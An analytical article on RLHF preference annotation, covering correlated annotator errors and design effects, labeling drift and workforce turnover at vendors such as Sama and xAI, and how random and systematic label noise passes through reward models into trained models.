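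## Are annotators' errors independent or shared?

A developer that can't find better annotators can pay for a larger number of annotators. But majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method provide their full benefit only if annotators' errors are independent. If annotators tend to get the same items wrong, extra votes mostly repeat earlier ones.

The rival views all give reasons to expect annotators to share errors. Annotators under one management learn one standard, workers facing the same deadline may take the same shortcut, and people may misread an unclear question in the same way. If these views are right about shared errors, a developer should spend its money on better instructions or a second source of annotators before buying more labels per item from the first source.

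### What correlation costs

Suppose n annotators each make an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total error is nσ², plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n annotators were independent, the variance of their average would be σ² / n, where σ² is the variance of a single annotator's error. A correlation of ρ between annotators' errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of annotators by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

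Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give an example in which 1,000 annotators, divided into groups of 200, make one judgment each. If errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 1,000 annotators provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. On a question that divides people evenly, the margin of error would rise from about 3 percentage points to about 14.

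Adding people to the same five groups would hardly help, because a group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent annotators, or 10 in this case. Dividing the same 1,000 people into 50 unrelated groups of 20 would reduce the design effect to 2.9 and make them worth about 345 independent annotators.

Correlation between annotators' errors makes an average less precise but doesn't shift it in a particular direction. A shared bias does shift it, by an amount that doesn't depend on the correlation or the number of annotators. In another example from the same paper, 20% of judgments come from people under stress, which makes them 15 points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. This raises the overall preference for such answers by 3 points.

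Agreement among annotators can't reveal a bias they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this for panels of AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), and the argument applies equally to people. If every judge scores long answers one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Only a check that doesn't rely on those judges can distinguish the two cases.

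### Indirect signs from OpenAI's projects

The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that nobody has directly measured the correlation among the annotators who supply preference comparisons, so the evidence is indirect.

One sign comes from OpenAI's Reddit project. On pairs of summaries that several annotators had judged, a single annotator matched the researchers 72% of the time. If annotators' errors were independent, a majority of three should match them more often:

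0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.373 + 0.435 ≈ 0.81

Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, so voting gained five points instead of the nine expected from independent errors. Shared errors would explain the shortfall, but so would differences in difficulty between pairs. Suppose annotators match the researchers on 90% of easy pairs and 54% of hard ones, and half the pairs are easy. The average is still 72%. A majority of three matches the researchers on 97% of the easy pairs and 56% of the hard ones, or about 77% overall. In this example, annotators err independently on any given pair, but their errors across all pairs have a correlation of 0.16 because they all make more mistakes on the hard ones.

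The researchers' mistakes could also explain the shortfall. When a researcher picks the worse summary, every annotator who picks the better one is marked wrong, so the annotators appear to share an error. Researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time, and annotators who match them 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. A majority of three annotators would then be right about 92% of the time but match the researchers only about 78% of the time. This check is rough because the 73% comes from a different selection of pairs, but it leaves almost no shortfall to explain. Afrin and Shihab prove that random mistakes in the reference answers look exactly like an error that all the judges share.

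The 77% is therefore poor evidence for shared errors. OpenAI's 2019 project provides better evidence, because its annotators apparently judged summaries by a shared standard that differed from the researchers', though they didn't do this for cheerful stories. The difficulty of the items can't explain this, since the researchers agreed with each other more often on the same items. A majority vote among the annotators would have followed their standard.

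### Where shared errors could come from

Instructions are an obvious source of shared errors because every annotator receives them. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, all received the advice to reward expressions of uncertainty. A vendor's training and gold questions can also spread a misunderstanding, and annotators who secretly use the same chatbot will share its mistakes.

Annotators may also bring shared biases to the work. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that annotators in the same demographic group tended to show the same bias in several crowdsourced datasets. They extended the kind of calculation Dawid and Skene introduced to estimate each group's bias as well. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes another method, EBCC, which divides each true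 label into subtypes and estimates how annotators' responses correlate within each one. For instance, "unsafe" might divide into blunt and subtle cases, and the method would no longer treat two annotators who both miss the subtle ones as independent.

Within the statistical view, these methods are the best way to handle shared errors. They should work when only some annotators share an error, but they can't correct an error that every annotator makes.

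Even in a large workforce, a few people can do most of the work. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that crowdworkers wrote to train and test language models. In one, CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote about 11,000 questions, but the five most productive wrote about 70% of them. If people's quirks are independent, the effective number of contributors is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the data, which is at most 10 for CommonsenseQA. It is at most about 31 for Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, where about 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

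Geva and colleagues also tested whether models learned the quirks of particular annotators. They trained a model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, without the questions written by five of its less productive annotators, then tested it on those questions. In five such tests with different annotators, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on randomly chosen questions.

To check whether the annotators they left out had simply written harder questions, the researchers held out the work of each of the most productive annotators and then moved a small part of it into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that work rose by 10 to 20 points for both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had evidently struggled because it had not seen the annotator's work before. The effect was slight in the third dataset, MNLI, which is far larger and whose annotators contributed more evenly.

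These crowdworkers wrote text, which leaves more room for personal style than choosing between two answers. The finding therefore applies more to demonstrations and rubrics than to preference comparisons. The small gap in InstructGPT's five-group test is consistent with this.

Stress is a more speculative source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over those that move on to advice. Annotators at one vendor often share schedules and read similar material, so a whole team might shift in the same direction. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect on comparisons as a hypothesis. They predict that the preference will grow with the amount of distressing material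 a person has read and be strongest for prompts about loneliness, loss or trauma. Vendors have the records to test the first prediction, but outside researchers don't.

### Did "delve" come from African annotators?

The best-known claim of this kind concerns the word "delve", which ChatGPT became notorious for overusing. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern wrote in The Guardian that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African annotators had passed it on to the model. Ugwuanyi (2026) disputes this explanation in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* and argues that it treats African English as a defect.

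Hern's explanation requires that "delve" be more common in the annotators' English, and that annotators write it or favor answers that contain it. Large text collections offer little support for the first condition. Ugwuanyi searched a collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in places such as Malaysia, India and Hong Kong, and less often in Nigeria and Ghana. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked 21 words that ChatGPT overuses against samples of English from many countries and found no country where they were especially common.

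Neither search settles the question. A country can rank below Malaysia and still use the word more than the United States does, and word use in newspapers may differ from word use in business letters. Most of Juzek and Ward's samples had only about a million words. In Ugwuanyi's news collection, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words before ChatGPT, so a sample of that size would probably contain it only once or twice.

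Juzek and Ward also tested the second part of the claim by asking 201 people in India to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT, one with several of the overused words and one without. When an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", participants preferred the other abstract about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. By then, participants may have recognized "delve" as a sign of AI writing, which ChatGPT's original annotators could not have done. Juzek and Ward had also told ChatGPT to work the words in, which probably made some of the abstracts worse.

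For a second experiment, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) recruited 400 participants who were closer to the people Hern had in mind, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. This time the test words were ones that Meta's Llama model used much more often after its later training than before it. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. Juzek and Ward discarded every abstract containing "delve" or another notorious word, so the experiment can't show what people thought of "delve" itself. Participants chose the abstract with more of the test words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

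Even this slight preference is uncertain, because the ratings are not independent. They came from about 210 people, after exclusions for inattention and haste, and covered only 30 pairs of abstracts. A test that treats every rating as independent makes the preference statistically significant. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its standard error is twice as large. That implies a design effect of about four, so the 4,039 ratings carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Juzek and Ward used the model to show that the preference differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%, which would mean no preference. The margin of error is about three points either way, so the result is compatible with 50%.

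The experiment also had no British or American participants. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that even a clear preference could have come from the participants' youth, or from a habit of skimming unfamiliar text for impressive words. The published evidence gives little support to the claim about African annotators but doesn't rule it out. A fairer test would show the same pairs to people in Nigeria, India and the United States, and give some of them less time.

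### How much error do AI judges share?

Researchers have measured shared errors far more thoroughly among AI judges than among human annotators, because having every model judge every item costs little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave 1,133 pairs of answers to ten judges: five open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

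The most accurate judges had more of their errors in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40), but the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. If human annotators behave similarly, a developer will gain little independence from a second vendor that recruits and trains the same kind of person.

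A panel's accuracy depends on more than its judges' independence, though. A mixed panel of 11 leading and open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows how to separate shared error from difficulty. Nine AI judges worked on language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli grouped the items by how much 100 people had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges. On the main task, the correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained little of it. Weighting the judges by accuracy or applying Dawid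 and Skene's method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Human annotators seem to be more independent than AI judges. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the task, while human annotators on the same items were worth 4.0 to 5.8. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 AI judges reproduced the spread of human opinion only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge came closer to the average human rating than 29 of 36 individual raters. But averaging more people's ratings improved the match substantially, while averaging more AI judges' ratings improved it only a little.

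These results give some support to the statistical view, which depends on people's errors being reasonably independent. They don't show how independent annotators' errors are after months of the same training and deadlines.

### Testing two pipelines on the same items

A developer could test whether errors are independent or shared by having two pipelines label the same items, where a pipeline is a group of annotators together with its instructions, training and checks. Suppose an in-house team and a vendor each have three people judge 1,000 pairs of answers, with some pairs shown twice to the same person. A panel of experts supplies reference answers, so the developer can see who was wrong on which pairs. The results in the table are invented.

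| Two judgments of the same pair by | Correlation between errors | What the judgments share |
|---|---|---|
| People in different pipelines | 0.10 | The item |
| Different people in one pipeline | 0.25 | The item and the pipeline |
| One person, asked twice | 0.55 | The item, the pipeline and the person |

Subtracting each row from the next separates the effects. The items account for 0.10 of the variation in errors, the pipeline for 0.15 and the individual annotator for 0.30. The remaining 0.45 comes from slips that even the same person doesn't repeat.

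Each result would favor a different remedy. A large item effect would support the view that the wording is to blame, and the developer should look at its questions first. A large pipeline effect would support the view that management or working conditions matter most. If most errors are individual quirks and slips, the developer can rely on a crowd, because voting can cancel them out.

At these correlations, six votes from one pipeline are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 independent votes. Taking three votes from each of the two pipelines lowers the average correlation to 0.16, which makes the six equivalent to about 3.3 independent votes. To learn whether the instructions caused the pipeline effect, the developer could give both groups the same instructions and repeat the test. If the effect remains, recruitment, training or working conditions are more likely causes.

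The test's weak point is its reference, because mistakes by the experts would raise the correlation in every row and look like an item effect. Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two references whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an expert panel and, for factual questions, a database. The developer measures one annotator's errors against the first reference and the other's against the second, so that neither reference's mistakes can create a false correlation. The test would also understate the pipeline effect if both pipelines hired from the same pool of freelancers.

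No developer seems to have published such a test. OpenAI could have run part of it during the Reddit project, when annotators from three suppliers judged items from a shared pool. Because the researchers gave everyone the same training, comparing errors within and between suppliers would have shown whether recruitment alone led annotators to make the same errors.

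## Does the labor arrangement control drift?

Large annotation projects run for months, long enough for labels to change. Suppose a developer's annotators picked the longer of two answers 55% of the time in January and 65% in June. They may have come to prefer longer answers. But the figure would also rise if new people had joined, if researchers had rewritten the instructions, or if the model had started writing better long answers. A developer can test each explanation separately.

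| What may have changed | Test |
|---|---|
| The same people judge differently | Give January's annotators some of January's pairs again |
| The workforce | Give the same pairs to newcomers and to people who were there in January |
| The instructions | Give a random half of the annotators the old instructions and the rest the new ones |
| The model's answers | Have June's annotators judge January's pairs |

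If June's annotators pick the longer answer in 55% of January's pairs, the model has probably changed and their standards have not.

The labor arrangement most directly affects the workforce. People come and go freely on a crowd platform, and a vendor can replace annotators without telling the customer, while a developer can try to keep its own team together. This is the main reason to expect less drift in-house. But a stable team doesn't prevent the other changes, and researchers who manage annotators directly can rewrite the instructions whenever they like.

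### Scores that moved with the model

Ziegler and colleagues ran into drift in an early version of OpenAI's 2019 project, which asked annotators to rate outputs from 1 to 10. The scores tended to shift during training as annotators got used to the changing model. For example, an annotator who gives a typical output a 7 may keep doing so after the typical output improves, so a better model gets the same score.

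Asking annotators to pick the best output avoids drift in strictness. An annotator who becomes stricter and would score every output two points lower still picks the same one. But annotators' choices will change if they start to care more about accuracy and less about style.

The researchers tracked the model's progress by regularly showing annotators two outputs from the original model alongside two from the current one. Because the original never changed, more wins for the current model normally meant that it had improved, but they could also have meant that annotators had come to like its style.

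Scale AI's gold questions became less useful during training for a similar reason. They used outputs from the original model, which at first looked like the rest of the work but became distinguishable as training changed the model. An annotator could then be careful only on the gold questions, or judge the old kind of output well and the new kind badly. Scale also adjusted its quality checks during the project, which is another way labels could change.

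Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to keep data quality high for long, and often discovered a drop only after a training run had ended. In one overnight run, the model itself went wrong when a bug reversed the reward. The instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any annotator stop the training, much as a worker at Toyota can pull a cord to report a problem. Annotators may see a change in the model before anyone else does, but they need a way to report it.

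### Repeating a fixed comparison

For the 2020 Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues expected "labeler drift" because new annotators would join and existing ones would change with practice. In most batches, they therefore included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a baseline model trained to imitate them. If annotators' preference between the two changed over time, their standards had probably changed too, because improvements in the model under training can't directly affect this fixed comparison.

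The preference stayed roughly constant, "within noise". How reassuring this is depends on the amount of noise. Suppose annotators prefer the human-written summary 60% of the time, and each batch contains 400 such judgments. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.0245

or about 2.5 percentage points. A batch could easily come out at 58% or 62% without any drift, so the developer can't recognize a real shift of that size. Comparing two batches is harder still, because both figures are uncertain. The next table shows how large a shift must be for the developer to have an 80% chance of noticing it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

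| Judgments in each batch | Shift needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |
| 6,400 | 2.4 points |

A developer can detect smaller changes by looking for a steady trend, and over ten batches of 400 judgments would usually notice a total change of about 7 points. These figures assume that judgments are independent. If 20 annotators supply 20 judgments each, and judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the standard error for 400 judgments rises from 2.5 to about 3.4 points.

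Stiennon and colleagues give no figures for the anchor, and they may have changed it along the way. They trained four successive reward models, each on all the labels collected so far. The first used 5,404 comparisons between human-written summaries and the first baseline. The second added 12,779 comparisons with a new baseline but none with the old one, and the later reward models followed the same pattern. Unless the researchers kept the repeated comparisons out of the training data, they were replacing the baseline each time. A constant preference would then be ambiguous, because if each baseline was slightly better than the last, that could cancel out annotators becoming harder on machine-written text.

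An anchor can also show whether turnover caused a shift, provided the developer knows who made each judgment. Suppose the preference rises from 60% to 66%. People who stayed throughout make 60% of the judgments in both periods, and their own rate has gone from 60% to 62%. The people who left were also at 60%, and their replacements are at 72%. The total change is

0.6 × (62 − 60) + 0.4 × (72 − 60) = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6 points

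Turnover accounts for four-fifths of it. A developer who saw only the total might retrain the people who had hardly changed.

### Asking the same person twice

Developers can detect smaller shifts by giving annotators the same pairs again. Suppose they change their answers on 14 of 100 pairs after three months. If 7 changes favor the longer answer and 7 the shorter, the annotators are probably inconsistent on close calls. If 12 favor the longer answer and 2 the shorter, their standard has probably moved, because chance would produce such a lopsided split only about 1% of the time. A hundred repeated pairs can reveal this ten-point shift about as well as two batches of 400 fresh ones. The main weakness is that annotators who recognize a pair may repeat their old answer out of habit.

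The evidence from repeated judgments is mostly about inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues' examples from PRISM show that one person's ratings can vary wildly, but not that a group's standards moved in one direction. Some of the favorable studies of Mechanical Turk that Fowler and colleagues cite measure how closely people's answers match when they retake a survey (test-retest reliability). The results are mildly reassuring about crowds, but people's answers about themselves may well be steadier than their judgments of a chatbot.

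Fatigue and item order could both be mistaken for drift. A tired annotator may check fewer facts at the end of a shift, and a decent answer may look poor after twenty excellent ones. If a vendor always sends the old model's answers in the morning and the new model's in the afternoon, fatigue will look like a difference between the models. Randomizing the order prevents this, and repeating some morning items in the afternoon would show how much fatigue affects the ratings.

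Outsiders can rarely check for either effect in preference data. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, the available datasets often include the time of each judgment but do not reliably identify the annotator. They usually lack records of breaks, workload and what the annotator had read before. A vendor may also move people between comparing answers and reviewing harmful content, so an annotator's earlier work could affect the next client's data.

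A developer with its own team can at least see the hours people work and the order of their tasks, but on a crowd platform it sees only the part of a worker's day it pays for. Nearly half of the Mechanical Turk workers in Fowler and colleagues' survey had completed more than 30 academic surveys in the previous week, and the median estimate among those workers was about 70, so some may have already been tired when they started this one.

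### Has Mechanical Turk become worse?

Mechanical Turk is reputed to have declined since about 2015, but there is stronger evidence that its workforce has changed than that its data have become worse. Fowler and colleagues report that leading social science journals published almost 50 papers using the platform in 2011 and almost 550 in 2015. Yet a typical laboratory could reach only about 7,300 workers. Many of them had already completed thousands of tasks, whereas only a handful of people took part habitually in the early days.

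Experienced workers may be faster and better at a task, but they also learn to recognize common questions, so a gold question that caught careless workers in 2012 may catch few of them after years of reuse. Approval ratings, which requesters use to screen workers, can also miss careless work. Early research found them a safe guide to quality, but Fowler and colleagues cite a later warning that they are probably too generous, because occasional requesters have little reason to check work carefully before approving it.

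Snow and colleagues' good results with Mechanical Turk in 2008 and Douglas and colleagues' poor ones in 2023 came from different tasks, so they don't establish a decline. The 2008 workers labeled short texts, while the 2023 participants answered a survey with strict exclusion rules. In 2025, Esch and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk did about as well as Prolific. To measure a decline, researchers would have to repeat the same task with the same checks and entry conditions over several years.

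### When the workforce changes suddenly

In-house teams can change abruptly too. In September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team, the company's largest, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* adds that the annotators' chat channel shrank from 1,500 members to just over 1,000, and that the dismissed workers lost access to xAI's systems immediately. Both articles draw on Business Insider's reporting. Asked about the layoffs, xAI pointed to its plans to hire more specialists. The Information also reported the layoffs and gave the same reason, that xAI was replacing generalists with people experienced in fields such as coding, finance and medicine.

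The team's management changed as well as its size. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* describes an order for some annotators to stop work and take tests that would decide their future roles. The order reportedly came from Diego Pasini, who had recently taken over the team. By June 2026 xAI had replaced him with an engineer from the satellite-internet service Starlink, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). New managers may bring new instructions, so comparing labels from before and after the layoffs could confuse the effect of the new management with that of the layoffs.

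Even a cut this large might not show up on an anchor. If 1,000 generalists prefer the longer answer 60% of the time and 500 specialists prefer it 70% of the time, dismissing half the generalists would raise the overall rate from 63.3% to 65%. A check with 400 judgments would probably miss this change, although the change could be much larger on some topics, such as medical questions. It could also be an improvement if the specialists notice mistakes that the generalists overlooked.

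Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI mainly unsettled Scale's customers, some of whom reportedly left, at least for a time. A developer that changes vendors may get new annotators, training and gold questions at once, though some of the annotators may be the same, since freelancers often work for several vendors. The developer could measure the effect of switching by having both vendors label the same few hundred pairs before the old contract ends, but a sudden break may leave no time for this.

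Sama, a data vendor that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 employees in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported, based on a letter to Sama's creditors, that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Once a vendor closes, a customer can no longer easily ask the same people to judge old items again, which makes it much harder to tell whether the old and new annotators had different standards.

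Turnover at Sama was partly deliberate even before this. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, notes that Sama said it wanted workers to move on within two years. If everyone did so and the workforce stayed the same size, at least a quarter of the workers would be replaced during a six-month project.

These disruptions are well documented, but their effect on labels is not. The developers and vendors don't seem to have published judgments of the same items from before and after the disruptions, so claims that the disruptions damaged or improved the data are guesses.

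### Can a stable team drift together?

OpenAI kept its good annotators throughout the Reddit project and saw no clear drift, as supporters of stable in-house teams would expect. But the project had no comparison group with higher turnover, and its anchor may have missed a shift of several points.

A stable team also has a drawback, because people who work together can drift in the same direction. Suppose each of 20 annotators drifts by about 5 points over a few months, some toward longer answers and some toward shorter ones. The team's average will typically move by about 1.1 points if they drift independently, but by about 3.6 if the correlation between their changes is 0.5.

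The practices that make direct management effective, such as discussing hard cases together, could increase this correlation. If one persuasive person becomes more tolerant of vague answers, others may follow, including the researchers who take part in the discussions. Agreement between annotators and researchers could then stay high or rise while everyone moves away from the original standard.

Newcomers can slow this drift if they learn from the original instructions and examples, but they will probably pick up the team's new habits if they learn mainly from colleagues. Some turnover may therefore help a close-knit team, although it makes a loosely managed workforce less predictable.

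A developer can check for shared drift by having its researchers judge a few hundred pairs at the start and record their reasons. Later, the current team and outsiders who have read only the original instructions can judge the same pairs without seeing the old answers. If the outsiders match the old answers more often than the team does, the team has probably drifted. The researchers should reread their reasons before correcting anyone, because months of practice may have taught the team something the researchers missed.

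## How much annotation error reaches the trained model?

How much a developer should spend on fixing mistakes or drift in its labels depends on the type of error. Training averages out random errors, such as misclicks, that are unrelated to what the answers contain, but it strengthens systematic errors that consistently favor one kind of answer, such as the longer or more flattering one.

### Random errors shrink a preference

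Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a random share e of the records show the wrong choice. A record favors A if the careful choice was A and the record is right, or if the careful choice was B and the record is wrong:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Subtracting one half from the recorded share gives (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Errors therefore multiply the lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, and the lead keeps its direction as long as e is below one half. The table shows the effect on a true preference of 80%. The score gap, log(share / (1 − share)), is the difference in scores at which a reward model predicts the recorded share. The last column gives the number of comparisons at which A's lead is twice its standard error, which is enough to be fairly sure that A is better.

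| Wrong records | Records favoring A | Score gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 11 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 17 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 31 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 69 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 278 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

More data can make up for random errors, but the amount needed rises steeply with the error rate. A developer needs about 6 times as many comparisons as with error-free data when 30% of records are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

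Random errors also weaken strong preferences the most. Suppose careful annotators reject a clumsy answer 60% of the time and a dangerous one 99% of the time. If 10% of the records are wrong, the score gap for the clumsy answer falls by a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. The gap for the dangerous answer falls by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11, so the reward model understates how bad the worst answers are.

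### A small consistent shift can grow

Now take two answers between which annotators would split evenly. Random errors leave the split at 50%. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of annotators under stress, a shared habit raises one answer's share to 53%. The shift then passes through training as follows:

1. Collecting more labels only measures the 53% more precisely.
2. To predict 53%, the reward model needs a score gap of log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12.
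3. Reinforcement learning, at its optimum, multiplies the odds of the favored answer by exp(score gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model.

With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3. If the model used to give the two answers equally often, it now gives the favored one 77% of the time. OpenAI's Reddit project used a β of 0.05 in its main training runs, which would make the factor 11.

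This idealized calculation assumes that the reward model fits the pair exactly and that reinforcement learning reaches the optimum. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it may miss a three-point shift or carry it over to other answers. The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the favored answer only 1% of the time, a factor of 3.3 raises the rate to about 3%.

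Training amplifies valid preferences by the same formula. If annotators would otherwise choose the better answer 80% of the time, a three-point shift toward the worse one still leaves a strong preference for the better one. A small bias therefore matters most when the answers are about equally good. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that no one has measured the size of the effect in real systems.

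### What happens when researchers damage the labels

Researchers can measure the effect of errors by adding some on purpose. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that additional errors do more damage as the error rate rises, much as the formula implies. Below 30% wrong labels, another ten points of error lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% wrong labels, but purely random labels made it worse.

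In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The average score gap shrank much faster, halving at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. For true preferences between 60% and 80%, the formula gives a halving point of 22% to 25%, between the two results.

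A developer that watches only accuracy could therefore miss serious damage. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Random errors can also produce a systematic bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and the reward model's score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed. The reward model apparently relied more on length because the labels contained less information about quality.

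To see how this affects the answers users get, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each damaged reward model to select the highest-scoring one. A reward model trained on Anthropic's original labels then scored the selected answers. The benefit of selection shrank as errors increased and disappeared at 50%, yet the damaged models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Because the original labels were the standard for comparison, the test measures the harm from the added errors but not from errors already in the data.

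*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and HelpSteer2 labels that also record how strongly people preferred an answer. The researchers replaced some labels with random draws from a seven-point scale. A random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of preferences. The table shows how often the reward model then picked the better answer on a standard test.

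| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | All questions | Harder chat questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% |

Accuracy on safety questions hardly changed until three-quarters of the labels were random, perhaps because the better answer was usually obvious. Accuracy on the harder chat questions began to fall as soon as some labels were randomized. Some other scores moved erratically, so small differences mean little.

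Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise by moving labels one level up or down the scale. Even when they moved every label, average accuracy was 84.6%. But they moved labels up and down equally often, so the changes largely canceled out. The test shows that reward models tolerate random mistakes about the strength of a preference, but it doesn't show whether they tolerate a consistent bias.

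### Are mistakes on close pairs harmless?

Annotators probably make most of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Wu found that wrong labels on such pairs can do more harm than wrong labels on easy ones. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The first result is a worst case, because Wu reversed every label among the close pairs, and annotators who guess would get about half of them right.

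In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a reversed label depended on the item. Standard training methods lost accuracy and win rate quickly as errors increased, while a method that estimates each item's chance of error still performed well. But the 2024 experiments found that different kinds of error did similar harm when they were equally frequent, so it is still unclear how much it matters which items are mislabeled.

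The error rate in real data is also uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset are wrong. If those errors were random and equally common in the test labels, no model could match more than 61% of the test labels. Wu's smaller model exceeded 61% even after training on data with 30% of the labels reversed. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the errors follow a pattern that models can learn. The second would be worse, because more data would not remove such errors.

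### Why deleting doubtful labels may not help

Stiennon and colleagues tried removing doubtful labels in the Reddit project. They used the annotators' confidence ratings to work out how sure each person had to be to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than the others did, but removing them still made the model worse. Leaving out the weakest annotators did not help either.

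One would expect this if most of the errors were random. The number of comparisons a developer needs is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2e)². That is 0.7² = 0.49 for a label that is right 85% of the time and 0.3² = 0.09 for one that is right 65% of the time, so the weaker label still has about a fifth of the value of the stronger one. Deleting labels also shrinks the dataset. In the Reddit project, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so deleting half of it would lower accuracy by about that much unless the remaining labels were clearly better.

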